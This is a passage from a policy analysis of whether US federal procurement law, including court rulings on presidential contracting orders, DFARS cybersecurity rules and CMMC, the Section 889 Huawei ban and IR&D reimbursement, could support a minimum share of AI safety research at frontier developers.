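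In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986), Wisconsin defended its ban on buying from companies that had broken labor law by arguing that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, calling the ban "tantamount to regulation". The ban applied automatically, whatever the state was buying, and its only plausible aim was to punish violations. Congress had given that job to the National Labor Relations Board, which had its own remedies. A private customer may boycott a company with a bad labor record, but the Court held that a government's power justifies special limits on how it buys.

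Ten years later an appeals court applied similar limits to the President. In March 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies not to award contracts above $100,000 to employers that hired permanent replacements for workers on a lawful strike. He justified the order on procurement grounds, saying that permanent replacements make strikes longer and deprive the employer of experienced workers, so the government gets worse service. Congress had recently considered a bill to outlaw the practice everywhere but had not passed it.

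In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order, which used federal contracts to stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. The judges noted that federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court did not find that Clinton had exceeded the Procurement Act, and it reaffirmed that the Act gives the President broad power. The order failed because it conflicted with labor law, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. The judges also observed that if the President's power had so few limits, a later president could require contractors to replace strikers permanently.

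During the case, the government conceded that an executive order could not conflict with a prohibition in the labor act or in other statutes. After losing, it asked for a rehearing and cited a section that makes authority under the Procurement Act "paramount" to other law. The court responded that this argument contradicted the government's concession, according to the text published by FindLaw.

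### The vaccine mandate and major questions

On September 9, 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to add a contract clause requiring contractors to ensure that their employees were vaccinated against COVID-19. The administration's guidance covered people who worked on federal contracts and most people who shared a workplace with them. Much as Bush had done with the posters, the administration justified the mandate by its effect on workers' output. It argued that vaccinated employees would miss fewer days and that contractors would finish the government's work with less delay.

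Three appeals courts ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit's *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), a later wage decision, summarizes much of their reasoning. The Sixth Circuit held that a statute's statement of purpose can help judges interpret the powers it grants but cannot create new ones. It concluded that the President may "carry out" the Act only by doing something the Act provides for. Judge Britt Grant of the Eleventh Circuit wrote that an order cannot rest on the Act's policy objectives alone, and the Fifth Circuit refused to treat the purpose clause as a broad grant of authority. The Fifth Circuit also stressed that no earlier president had used procurement rules to impose a duty on individual employees through their employer.

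The courts' second reason was the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly if it wants the executive branch to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Act's general words about an economical purchasing system did not clearly authorize the President to decide whether millions of people should be vaccinated. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in June 2022, in a case about power plants, while the vaccine suits were pending. *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes the doctrine as a common theme of the three vaccine decisions.

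Under *Kahn*, judges ask whether the President has plausibly linked an order to economy and efficiency. The major questions doctrine allows them to reject an order that passes this test if it is too large or too unusual to rest on the Procurement Act's general language.

In April 2023, the Ninth Circuit disagreed with the other three courts and upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden*. It treated the purpose clause as part of the President's authority and applied a permissive version of the nexus test. It also held that the major questions doctrine did not apply to the President's own actions, as opposed to an agency's. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the Ninth Circuit was the only appeals court to uphold the mandate.

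President Biden rescinded the mandate on May 9, 2023, before the ruling had taken formal effect, according to a later order in the Ninth Circuit's *Kristin Mayes v. Joseph Biden*. The court vacated its opinion that December because the case was moot. Lawyers can still cite the reasoning, but no judge has to follow it.

### The split over the minimum wage

President Obama set the minimum wage for federal contractors at $10.10 an hour in 2014, and nobody challenged the Labor Department's rule. In 2018 President Trump exempted some seasonal recreation businesses but otherwise kept it. President Biden raised the wage to $15 in 2021, and inflation adjustments had brought it to $17.20 by January 2024. The requirement covered only people working on or in connection with federal contracts.

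The Labor Department estimated that the increase would cost contractors $1.7 billion a year. It expected higher productivity and lower turnover and absenteeism to offset some of that cost, but did not estimate the savings. States and businesses sued, and the appeals courts issued conflicting rulings.

The Tenth Circuit upheld the increase in 2024 in *Bradford v. Department of Labor*. Judge Allison Eid dissented. According to *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, she thought the Procurement Act itself was unconstitutional because it gave the President "nearly unfettered power" to make policy. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without adequate limits. Her reasoning would end all of these orders. The law firm Jackson Lewis lists a petition for Supreme Court review, which the justices denied in January 2025.

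In November 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one in favor of four states that had challenged the wage order. It held that section 101 gives the President no power, so even a close connection between higher wages and efficiency would not authorize the order. In support, the majority pointed to narrow provisions elsewhere in the Act, such as one requiring agencies to keep their furniture when they move offices unless replacing it would be more economical and efficient. Congress would hardly have needed to write such rules if the President already had a general power to do whatever was efficient.

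Agencies already have statutory power to specify the terms of their contracts, and Judge Gabriel Sanchez argued in dissent that the Act lets the President direct how they use it. This may be the best answer to the majority, because it connects the order to a power that Congress plainly gave the agencies. But an agency's power to set the terms of a purchase does not obviously include terms about parts of the company that have nothing to do with the purchase.

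The Ninth Circuit majority rejected one of the states' arguments, holding that the major questions doctrine did not apply because the wage order was not a "transformative" expansion of presidential power. But it found that the Labor Department had acted arbitrarily by failing to consider alternatives to a $15 minimum wage. That finding could matter for any rule that sets a number. If an agency required 10 percent of research spending to go to safety, a court using the same approach would ask whether the agency had considered 5 percent, or a different kind of measure.

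On February 4, 2025, a Fifth Circuit panel sided with the President and reversed an injunction a Texas court had granted three states. That ruling lasted less than two months. President Trump rescinded the wage order on March 14, before the ruling had taken formal effect (Fifth Circuit, *Texas v. Biden*, 2025). Both sides then agreed that the appeal was moot and that the judges should vacate their opinion (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot*, 2025). That September, the Fifth Circuit again declared a challenge to the wage moot (Spezzamonte, *5th Circ. Declares Federal Contractor Minimum Wage Moot*, 2025).

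No later appeals decision appears to have resolved the disagreement. The Ninth and Fifth Circuits each upheld a presidential order, then withdrew the opinion because the order was no longer in force. A president who wants to rely on the broad reading can still cite *Kahn* and the Tenth Circuit's ruling, but not the two rulings that would have helped most in the Ninth and Fifth Circuits. An appeals court's interpretation binds only the trial courts in its own region, and several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

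### A climate target for the whole company

None of these orders told a company how to divide its own resources, though a proposal on greenhouse gases came closer. In May 2021 President Biden asked the FAR Council to consider requiring large contractors to disclose their emissions and set targets for reducing them, and the Council published a draft rule in November 2022.

The draft sorted companies by how much federal contract money they had received in the previous year. It would have required those with more than $7.5 million to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they bought. Those with more than $50 million would also have had to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and from the use of their products. Unless an exception applied, these larger contractors would also have had to set a reduction target in line with the Paris climate agreement and get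 it validated by the Science Based Targets initiative, a private body that reviews corporate climate plans. Small businesses would not have had to set targets.

The target would have covered the whole business, so a manufacturer that made 2 percent of its sales to the government would also have needed a plan for the factories that produced the other 98 percent. The Council planned to enforce the rule through the responsibility determination that contracting officers make before awarding a contract. A company that had not reported its emissions or set its target would normally have failed it.

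The draft climate rule closely resembled a safety research floor, but it was less demanding in one way. Each company would have proposed its own target and chosen how to reach it, and the draft did not make a contractor ineligible merely for missing the target later. A floor would set the same minimum for every company and treat a shortfall as a breach.

The Council argued that measuring emissions would help contractors find waste and show agencies which suppliers were exposed to climate risks. Critics replied that the rule had little to do with what the government was buying and that it gave a private organization control over who could win federal contracts. The Council withdrew the draft in January 2025, so no court had to rule on these arguments. The draft shows that procurement officials thought they could write a company-wide target into the FAR, but not that they were right, and an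 unfinished rule is poor evidence of an established practice.

### The nexus test as a set of questions

The same four questions come up in most of these cases, though no court has turned the nexus test into a checklist. They matter mainly where judges accept the broad reading of the Act. A court that follows the narrow reading will first ask which operative provision the order carries out, and the government may lose on that question.

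In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the D.C. Circuit distinguished orders that govern the contracted work from orders that govern the firm as a whole. President Bush had told agencies neither to require nor to forbid union agreements on federally funded construction projects. The court upheld his order because it concerned only projects in which the government had a stake. Clinton's order on strikers was different, the court said, because it disqualified companies for conduct "unrelated to any work they were doing for the Government" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). Orders that reach beyond the contracted work are regulation rather than ordinary purchasing, but they can still be legal, and *Kahn* and *Chao* both allowed them. However, they can conflict with other statutes, and it is usually harder to explain how they save money.

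A procurement order is easier to defend in court if earlier orders resemble it. In *Kahn*, the judges relied on decades of similar orders that Congress had left alone. The vaccine mandate fared worse under the major questions doctrine because it had no close predecessor. The wage order had two, and even a court that ruled against it did not apply the doctrine. A president with a new kind of condition would do better to start with a narrow version and build on it, although that may take longer than one presidency.

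Courts that apply *Kahn* have usually accepted a reasonable explanation from the President of how an order will save money. In 2008 President Bush required contractors to use E-Verify, a federal system for checking whether people may legally work in the United States. The resulting clause generally covered a contractor's new hires across the country, including those who did no government work. Bush argued that companies with careful checks are less likely to face immigration raids and are therefore more dependable suppliers. A federal court in Maryland accepted this in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court required the explanation to be "reasonable and rational" but did not require evidence in a record. Evidence would still help, given what happened in *Liberty Mutual* and to the Labor Department's choice of $15.

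Even a well-explained order can fail because it conflicts with a statute, as *Reich* shows, and Congress can create a conflict after the President has acted. A draft order circulated in 2011 would have required contractors to disclose certain political contributions. Congress had considered similar legislation but had not enacted it. It then barred defense agencies from demanding this information and barred other agencies from using appropriated money to require it from bidders. That ended the dispute without a court having to apply the nexus test.

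## Cybersecurity clauses and the Huawei equipment ban

Congress and the Department of War have both used contracts to make suppliers more secure, but their rules differ in how much of a supplier's business they cover. The department's cybersecurity clauses apply wherever a contractor keeps sensitive government data, so a company can leave most of its business outside them by keeping the data in one place. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the "Huawei ban", bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in an office that does no federal work.

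### Security rules that follow the data

The main cybersecurity clause is 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's additions to the FAR. The clause goes into every contract except those solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, according to *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012*, a summary from ND-ISAC, an information-sharing group for defense companies. A standard AI subscription might therefore be exempt.

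In other contracts the clause has little effect until the contractor handles "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects and that the contractor receives from the department or produces while doing the work. Under *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the DFARS rules behind the clause, technical information includes engineering drawings, data sets and source code. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, a company has to work out for itself which information needs protection and where it will be stored, so it can't just wait for someone to label the data.

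The contractor must provide "adequate security" for any system that stores, processes or transmits the protected information. For most systems the contractor owns, this means meeting at least the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard that covers matters such as staff training and two-factor authentication. The contractor must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It must include the clause in a subcontract only if the work involves the protected information or operationally critical support.

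A company could meet the 110 requirements across its whole network, but it is often cheaper to build an enclave, a separate part of its systems that holds the government's data. Suppose the hypothetical developer assigns 80 engineers to adapt a model for the Navy, using protected test data. It would first trace every place the data could go, including backups and email. It would then set up separate storage and user accounts, encrypt the data, and block connections to the rest of the company. Only the 80 engineers would have access to the enclave, and they would do all their Navy work there. The developer would then describe the enclave's boundary in a security plan and have the enclave assessed.

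The company's main laboratories, with their thousands of researchers and training computers, would remain outside the rules as long as no protected data reached them. The consulting firm Elevate Consult reports that the certification program's organizers confirmed in May 2026 that certificates cover individual systems rather than whole companies.

An enclave makes sense for data security because the government mainly wants to protect its own data, but it would defeat a safety research floor. If the developer could draw the boundary, it could put 10 safety researchers and 90 other researchers in a federal unit and report a share of 10 percent, while the laboratories that build its frontier models carried on as before. A drafter who borrowed the DFARS approach to scope would write a rule that covered only the contracted work, whatever percentage the rule required.

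### From self-assessment to outside audits

For years, defense contractors assessed their own compliance, and audits suggest that many did it badly. Schoemaker recounts that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found them missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. In 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Nineteen companies are too few to estimate a rate for an industry of about 200,000, but these results make it hard to put much trust in self-assessment.

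The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors meet security requirements that mostly applied to them already. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
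| 1 | Non-public information provided or produced under a contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy protects | 110 | The company or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The department's buyers choose the level based on the sensitivity of the data, and a bidder must already hold the required CMMC status to be awarded the contract.

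*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the long development of CMMC back to a 2010 executive order that created a common system for controlled unclassified information. By the end of 2017, defense contractors that handled this information had to follow the NIST standard. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers, and the first version of CMMC came into force that year.

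The first version would have sent outside auditors to most suppliers. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry, objected to the cost and complexity. The department announced a simpler version in November 2021. According to Schoemaker, the revised plans cut the number of vendors needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. The department finished the program rule in October 2024 and the matching contract rule in September 2025.

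On November 10, 2025, the department began phasing CMMC into its contracts. Companies could satisfy the first phase mostly by assessing themselves. Outside assessments were to begin in November 2026 and government-led assessments a year later. CMMC was to apply to all covered contracts from November 2028, 18 years after the original order.

### The pause in 2026

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department suspended the move to outside assessments, four months before it was due. DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, which implemented the suspension, limits buyers to requiring self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Buyers must remove requirements for outside or government certification from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts at the next option period or routine modification. The department can still conduct some assessments itself, and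 the underlying DFARS clause remains in force.

Few companies had been certified by then. ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), a security company's tally, shows that 269 of the 277 Level 2 assessments completed by July 2025 were successful. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a compliance company's record of the program, puts the number of Level 2 certificates at 1,074 in March 2026, about 1.4 percent of the 78,085 audits in the revised plan. Nearly everyone failed in the two audits, whereas 97 percent passed the early assessments, presumably because the companies that volunteered first were the ones that expected to pass.

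The program also had few people to carry out assessments. In December 2025 it had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. GAO found that the department had not documented what it would do if these were too few, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of the assessments.

Cost was the department's main public reason for the pause. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated in July that compliance could cost a small firm up to about $593,800 per certification. A firm that assesses itself would still spend about $388,600, according to Secureframe, so roughly two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside auditor. CSIS similarly notes that the department itself estimated $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment and affirmation, with about $31,000 going to the assessment firm and the rest to preparation and staff time. That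 estimate left out the cost of fixing the network, because contractors should have done that years earlier.

The department's chief information officer said in September that she had received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half of respondents supported the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). *CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, reports that internal summaries covered 997 of the responses and that many respondents complained about software licenses, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance, credit for work under other security frameworks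 and a narrower restart of the second phase among the options. The department had approved none of them by the end of October.

Before the pause, some large contractors went further than the government required. L3Harris Missile Solutions gave certain suppliers until July 30 to prove they had Level 2 certification, and Lockheed Martin let suppliers at that level skip its cyber risk survey. These companies have their own reason to care, since a supplier's weak network can expose their designs. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, found that most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still pursuing it after the pause. A safety research floor would get less help from contractors, because an aircraft maker that buys an AI model has good reason to care whether the model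 leaks its data, but much less reason to care what share of the developer's researchers work on safety.

The shortage of auditors should be less of a concern for a floor on safety research, because there are only a few frontier developers and a small team could visit all of them. But the team would have no counterpart to NIST SP 800-171. An assessor can check a system's security by trying to log in without a second authentication factor. No similar test settles whether a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, product development or both.

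### What companies misstated

Contractors score themselves against the NIST standard. A perfect score is 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points depending on its importance, so a company that has met none of them scores minus 203. The department records the scores in a database that contracting officials can consult. Because the score is a single number, a false score is easy to allege in a False Claims Act case.

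MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defense contractor, settled for $4.6 million in 2025. It had given itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it the true score was minus 142, but according to the Justice Department, MORSE did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The delay probably hurt MORSE more than the original mistake, because the law punishes knowing falsehoods.

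LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 over government allegations that it had failed to put required security controls in place between May 2021 and March 2025. The allegations covered some controls whose absence could lead to the theft of sensitive defense information, Secureframe reports. Government assessors had scored the company's security at minus 170.

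Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed in 2025 to pay $875,000 to settle a case that was partly about which systems a cybersecurity score should cover. The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had submitted a score of 98 for its whole campus, although it had no campus-wide system. The department also alleged that a laboratory doing defense research lacked required antivirus software. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team had brought the case as whistleblowers.

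Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid a larger settlement, $8.4 million, also in 2025. The government alleged that Raytheon had worked on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts using an internal development system that lacked the required protections. None of these settlements is a court finding of liability, but they show that a contractor can owe money for misstating its security even without a breach, as Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out.

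The pause in outside assessments increases this risk for companies, because their own statements are now the main evidence of compliance. Ramish and Prince (2026) add in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that CMMC still lets a company postpone only a limited set of controls, for no more than 180 days. A contractor that affirms full compliance while planning to catch up later may already have made a false statement.

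The record of these scores is discouraging for a safety research floor, which would also depend on a number that the company reports about itself. MORSE's score was wrong by 246 points, even though a consultant could calculate it from a fixed list. A developer reporting its safety share would have far more room for honest disagreement, and therefore a better defense against an accusation of lying. The settlements may also be too small to deter it, since $4.6 million or even $8.4 million is far less than the $700 million a year that the hypothetical developer would have to redirect. The comparison is a little unfair, because these cases mostly involved much smaller contracts than a frontier developer might hold, and a court could award a great deal more.

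### A ban that covers the company itself

Section 889 began with a worry that Chinese equipment could let Beijing spy on American networks. The law covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, but only when used for certain security purposes. The five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates are covered too, and the Secretary of Defense can add other companies that the Chinese government owns or controls.

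One part of the section, in force since August 2019, is an ordinary purchasing rule that stops agencies from buying the equipment or services that depend on it. A second part took effect a year later and forbids agencies to contract with "an entity that uses any equipment, system, or service that uses covered telecommunications equipment". The listed equipment must be a "substantial or essential component" of the system or critical technology within it. The FAR defines a substantial or essential component as one necessary for the system to work properly. Congress exempted equipment that cannot route user data or give anyone a view of it.

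Under the FAR clause, the second part of the ban applies "regardless of whether that use is in performance of work under a Federal contract". If the hypothetical developer used a Huawei router to run the network in its Madrid sales office, it could not truthfully say that it used no covered equipment, even if nobody in that office had ever done work for the US government. An enclave would not solve the problem, so the developer would have to replace the router or obtain a waiver.

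A contractor also could not avoid the Huawei ban by selling only standard products. The ban covers commercially available off-the-shelf items and even very small purchases, while the DFARS data clause largely does not apply to either. This coverage is a useful precedent for a floor on safety research share because agencies buy much of their AI as a commercial product.

Each bidder must state whether it uses covered equipment after making a "reasonable inquiry". The FAR defines this as an inquiry designed to uncover information the company already has about who made its equipment or provides its services. The company does not need an internal or outside audit. It might search its purchase records and ask its network managers and internet provider. It could not ignore an inventory that listed the Madrid router, but it would not have to inspect every cabinet. If it finds covered equipment during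 a contract, it must tell the contracting officer within one business day and explain its response within another ten business days.

Even this mild standard was expensive. When the FAR Council issued the rule in July 2020, it estimated that contractors would spend more than $10 billion in the first year, mostly on learning the rule and on finding and replacing equipment. A yes-or-no condition can cost a lot when it covers whole companies.

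An agency head could grant a company a single waiver from the ban on use, ending no later than August 2022, if the company justified the extra time, disclosed the covered equipment in its supply chain and presented a plan to remove it. The Director of National Intelligence can also grant waivers in the interest of national security, without that end date. In August 2020 the Director gave the Pentagon a short waiver so that it could keep buying lower-risk goods. A floor on safety research share could also allow extra time in exchange for a plan. A developer at 3 percent would then have a few years to hire safety researchers, instead of having to relabel existing staff as safety researchers immediately.

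The ban on using covered equipment applies to the legal entity that bids for the contract, not automatically to its parent, subsidiaries or sister companies. The FAR Council considered extending it to affiliates in the United States from August 2021, but had not done so by that date. The ban on use also doesn't apply to subcontractors, although the main contractor must include the ban on supplying covered equipment in its subcontracts.

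So the developer could keep its Huawei router if a separate Spanish subsidiary owned it and the American bidder did not use it. That loophole is tolerable for an equipment ban, because the American company's own network would still be free of banned equipment. A minimum safety research share would have to close the loophole with something like the Labor Department's single-entity test.

Huawei challenged the law in a federal court in Texas, arguing among other things that Congress had punished it without trial. In February 2020 the judge ruled for the government. He reasoned that Congress was protecting federal networks and deciding how to spend federal money, and that Huawei remained free to sell to private customers. The ruling resolved less than someone drafting a minimum safety research share might want, because the plaintiff made the banned equipment. A contractor with a forgotten router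 in its Madrid office would have argued instead that the government had no business regulating that office.

Still, section 889 is strong evidence that Congress can use purchasing to impose a workable condition on a contractor's whole business. Because Congress wrote this rule itself, section 889 does not show that a president could do the same under the Procurement Act.

The Huawei ban is also much simpler to check than a floor on safety research share would be. An inspector can usually tell whether a router comes from Huawei by reading the label. Once a company has removed the equipment, it complies, regardless of its revenue or headcount the next year. But a developer's safety share can fall even if it cuts no safety projects, because the rest of its research has grown faster. To verify the share, an inspector would need the whole research budget, a rule for classifying every project in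 it, and a way to divide the cost of computers and staff shared between projects.

Drafters could make a safety condition more like section 889 by basing it on something a company either has or lacks, such as the completed safety evaluation that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. The government could check that far more easily. But a developer could meet such a condition with one small team and leave the other 97 percent of its research budget unchanged.

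## Rules on contractors' own research and spending

A safety research floor would apply mostly to research that a developer chooses to do without an agency ordering it. Defense contractors do a lot of this research, and the Department of War pays part of the cost. Since 1970, Congress and the department have tried several ways to steer it toward military needs and have abandoned most of them.

### How the government pays for research it did not order

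The purchasing rules call contractors' own research independent research and development (IR&D). The FAR's *Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* defines it as basic research, applied research, development and concept studies that no contract requires and no grant supports. These four categories do not depend on the purpose of the research, so a company's IR&D accounts would not separate safety projects from the rest.

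The contractor picks its research projects and pays for them first, then recovers part of the money through overhead, the shared costs that a company spreads across its customers. Cost Accounting Standard 420, which the FAR incorporates, governs how a company adds up its research costs and divides them among its contracts. *Application of CAS 420*, a guide by the consulting firm Redstone GCI, notes that small contractors have to follow the standard too. A division normally spreads its research costs on the same basis as its general administrative expenses, so a contract that accounts for more of the division's costs carries more of the research costs.

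Suppose a radar maker spends $50 million a year on research it chooses itself. By cost, 40 percent of its business is cost-reimbursement work for the department and 60 percent is private sales. The department would repay $20 million of the research spending along with the direct costs of the contract work, and the company would have to recover the other $30 million from its private customers. If the company then started another $1 million project, the department would in effect pay $400,000 of it without having chosen the project.

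The government has this influence only because its payments depend on the contractor's costs. Under a firm fixed-price contract, it pays the agreed sum whatever the contractor spends. Officials may consider expected overhead when they negotiate the price, but they cannot later refuse to pay research costs, because the contractor does not bill them for those costs.

A contractor saves money by keeping its main laboratories outside a security enclave. It still benefits from including them in its independent research and development (IR&D) accounts, because it can count research that benefits the whole company as corporate overhead and charge part of that overhead to federal contracts.

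### From negotiated ceilings to the contractor's choice

In 1970 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for contractors' independent research and development (IR&D) that had no potential relationship to a military function or operation. Large contractors had to negotiate ceilings on what the department would reimburse, and government specialists reviewed the technical quality of their work. Contractors could still research whatever they liked, but they had to pay for irrelevant projects and any spending above the ceiling themselves. Even these early rules did not set a minimum for any kind of research.

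Congress rewrote the law in December 1991. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the new version applied to contractors' fiscal years beginning on or after October 1, 1992. The ceilings disappeared over the next few years, and the test became whether a project was of "potential interest" to the department. This covered a wide range of work. AcqNotes' *Independent Research & Development* reproduces a list of purposes that includes technologies with both civilian and military uses, environmental cleanup and cutting pollution from factories. Congress could have added AI safety to such a list, which would have made a company's safety projects reimbursable without requiring it to do any.

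The Department of Defense tried to regain some influence with a rule issued on November 4, 2016. Under the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), major contractors could recover the cost of a new project only if they discussed it with the department's technical staff before spending money on it. The rule did not require the department's approval, but public commenters were still concerned that the department would favor certain projects.

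Congress took the opposite approach in a law enacted seven weeks later, on December 23, 2016. The law, now section 3762 of Title 10, requires the department to treat IR&D as a "fair and reasonable" expense. It also forbids reimbursement rules that would "infringe on the independence of a contractor to choose which technologies to pursue", provided the contractor's chief executive determines that the spending will advance the department's future technology needs.

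The 2016 rule requiring contractors to discuss their research with the Department of Defense was in effect for ten months before the department stopped applying it. PBMares, an accounting firm, reports that on September 14, 2017 the department's pricing director told contracting officers to stop requiring the discussions. The Department of Defense (2018) repealed the requirement the following August, on the recommendation of a task force for cutting regulation.

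Section 3762 is a serious obstacle to a safety research floor at the Department of War. If the department refused to reimburse independent research and development unless 10 percent of it went to safety, the contractor could reply that its chief executive had already found the existing projects useful. The section restricts only the rules on reimbursement, so its wording might not cover a separate contract clause. But a developer could sue and argue that a presidential purchasing policy may not undo a choice Congress has made. Employers won with that argument against President Clinton's order on strikers. The section does not cover civilian agencies.

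### A minimum share that the chief executive certifies

The Department of Defense did not write the contractor's chief executive's role into its regulations until January 2023. Department officials no longer judge whether a project is of potential interest. Under the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023), a major contractor can recover either the share of its independent research and development (IR&D) costs allocated to its defense contracts or the total IR&D costs that its chief executive has determined will advance the department's needs, whichever is smaller.

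For the radar maker, the first amount is $20 million. If its chief executive decides that only $12 million of the $50 million program will be useful to the department, the company recovers $12 million and loses $8 million. If the useful part is $20 million or more, the company recovers the full $20 million and can spend the remaining $30 million on anything, including radars for fishing boats. To recover the full $20 million, the company has to devote at least 40 percent of its research to the department's needs, which equals the department's share of its costs.

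This rule is probably the closest thing in federal purchasing to a minimum research share, though it is lenient. A company that falls below 40 percent loses some reimbursement but is not in breach. The chief executive alone judges whether research will "advance the needs of DoD." The department proposed requiring companies to submit a statement of that judgment, but dropped the idea because the statute did not require one. Companies complained that the phrase was ambiguous and subjective, but the department kept it because Congress had chosen the words. A minimum share for safety research would raise the same complaint, with much more money at stake.

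The rules are more useful as a model for reporting. A contractor counts as major if its larger divisions charged more than $11 million in IR&D and bidding costs to covered defense contracts in the previous year. It must enter each IR&D project in a government database and update the entry at least once a year, or it cannot recover the project's cost. By the department's count, 31 contractors have made 99 percent of the entries. A similar list of frontier developers would be shorter, and the department's experience suggests that companies will report each research project they choose to pursue to the government if payment depends on it.

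An individual buying office could not make these rules stricter, because they forbid any supplement that limits the recovery of IR&D costs. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 31* kept that prohibition when it replaced the older text on February 1, 2026.

### What contractors chose to study

GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020) put reimbursement at $4 billion to $5 billion a year and found that the Defense Department did not know how the projects fitted into its technology plans. The department already had the project database, so the problem was mainly that it did not use the information. GAO recommended that officials review industry's projects every year as part of their planning, and the department agreed.

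GAO also compared projects completed in 2018 with the department's modernization priorities, which included artificial intelligence, autonomy and hypersonic weapons. About 40 percent matched. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, gives that figure as a share of projects, while Government Executive (2020) gives it as a share of the money.

The Lexington Institute thought the comparison was unfair because the priorities did not exist when companies began the projects and GAO left out secret research. It also argued that closer alignment could undercut the reason for paying for independent research, which is that companies sometimes see possibilities that officials miss. The objection about timing is strong, since companies can't plan projects around priorities that don't exist yet. It would apply to safety research too. If the government fixed a list of approved safety topics, developers would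 have good reason to keep funding those topics after other problems had become more important.

None of this shows how contractors would have behaved under tighter rules. Evidence from the 1980s suggests they respond strongly to the prospect of sales. The economist Frank Lichtenberg estimated in 1988 that each extra dollar of competitively awarded federal contracts led companies to spend about 54 cents more on their own research. If AI developers behave similarly, a scoring preference for safety might prompt more research than its modest legal force suggests, as long as the contracts were large enough to be worth competing for.

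Research became a lower spending priority for contractors despite generous reimbursement. A 2023 Pentagon review, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes, found that defense contractors became more profitable between 2009 and 2019 but spent a smaller share of revenue on IR&D and capital investment. The share they spent on stock buybacks rose from 3.7 to 6.4 percent.

### Fixed shares at the national laboratories

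Congress has set a minimum research share at the nuclear weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos, which the government owns and pays contractors to run. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* requires the Secretary of Energy to set aside at least 5 percent of the money the Energy Department gives a national security laboratory for national security work. The laboratory's director spends this share on creative research that keeps the laboratory strong in defense-related science.

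The law also sets a maximum, which was 7 percent in the older section of the U.S. Code that Congress repealed when it moved the program to Title 10. A laboratory with $2 billion of this funding would therefore have had between $100 million and $140 million for projects its director chose.

Other laboratories have a maximum but no minimum, and the laws differ on the maximum. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed Research and Development* lets the Secretary allow contractor-run laboratories up to 8 percent and weapons plants up to 4 percent. The Department of Energy's *Legislative History* lists a 2014 spending law that capped the laboratories' share at 6 percent for that year and later ones.

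A fixed share is practical here because the government is dividing its own money. The Energy Department provides the funds, so it knows the total, and the contractor that runs the laboratory does not have to take money from its shareholders or from a product it hoped to sell. Congress applied the 5 percent minimum only to federal funds, even though the government owns the laboratory. If the laboratory also earned $500 million from other customers, the minimum would not apply to that income.

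The laboratories also don't have to classify research by subject. A project counts if the director selected it under the department's rules, and an auditor can check that by looking for the approval. A contract could do the same by giving a developer's safety chief sole control of 10 percent of the research budget and counting whatever that person approved. That would be much easier to audit than a rule based on subject, although the company would still choose the safety chief.

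### Buybacks, executive pay and investment

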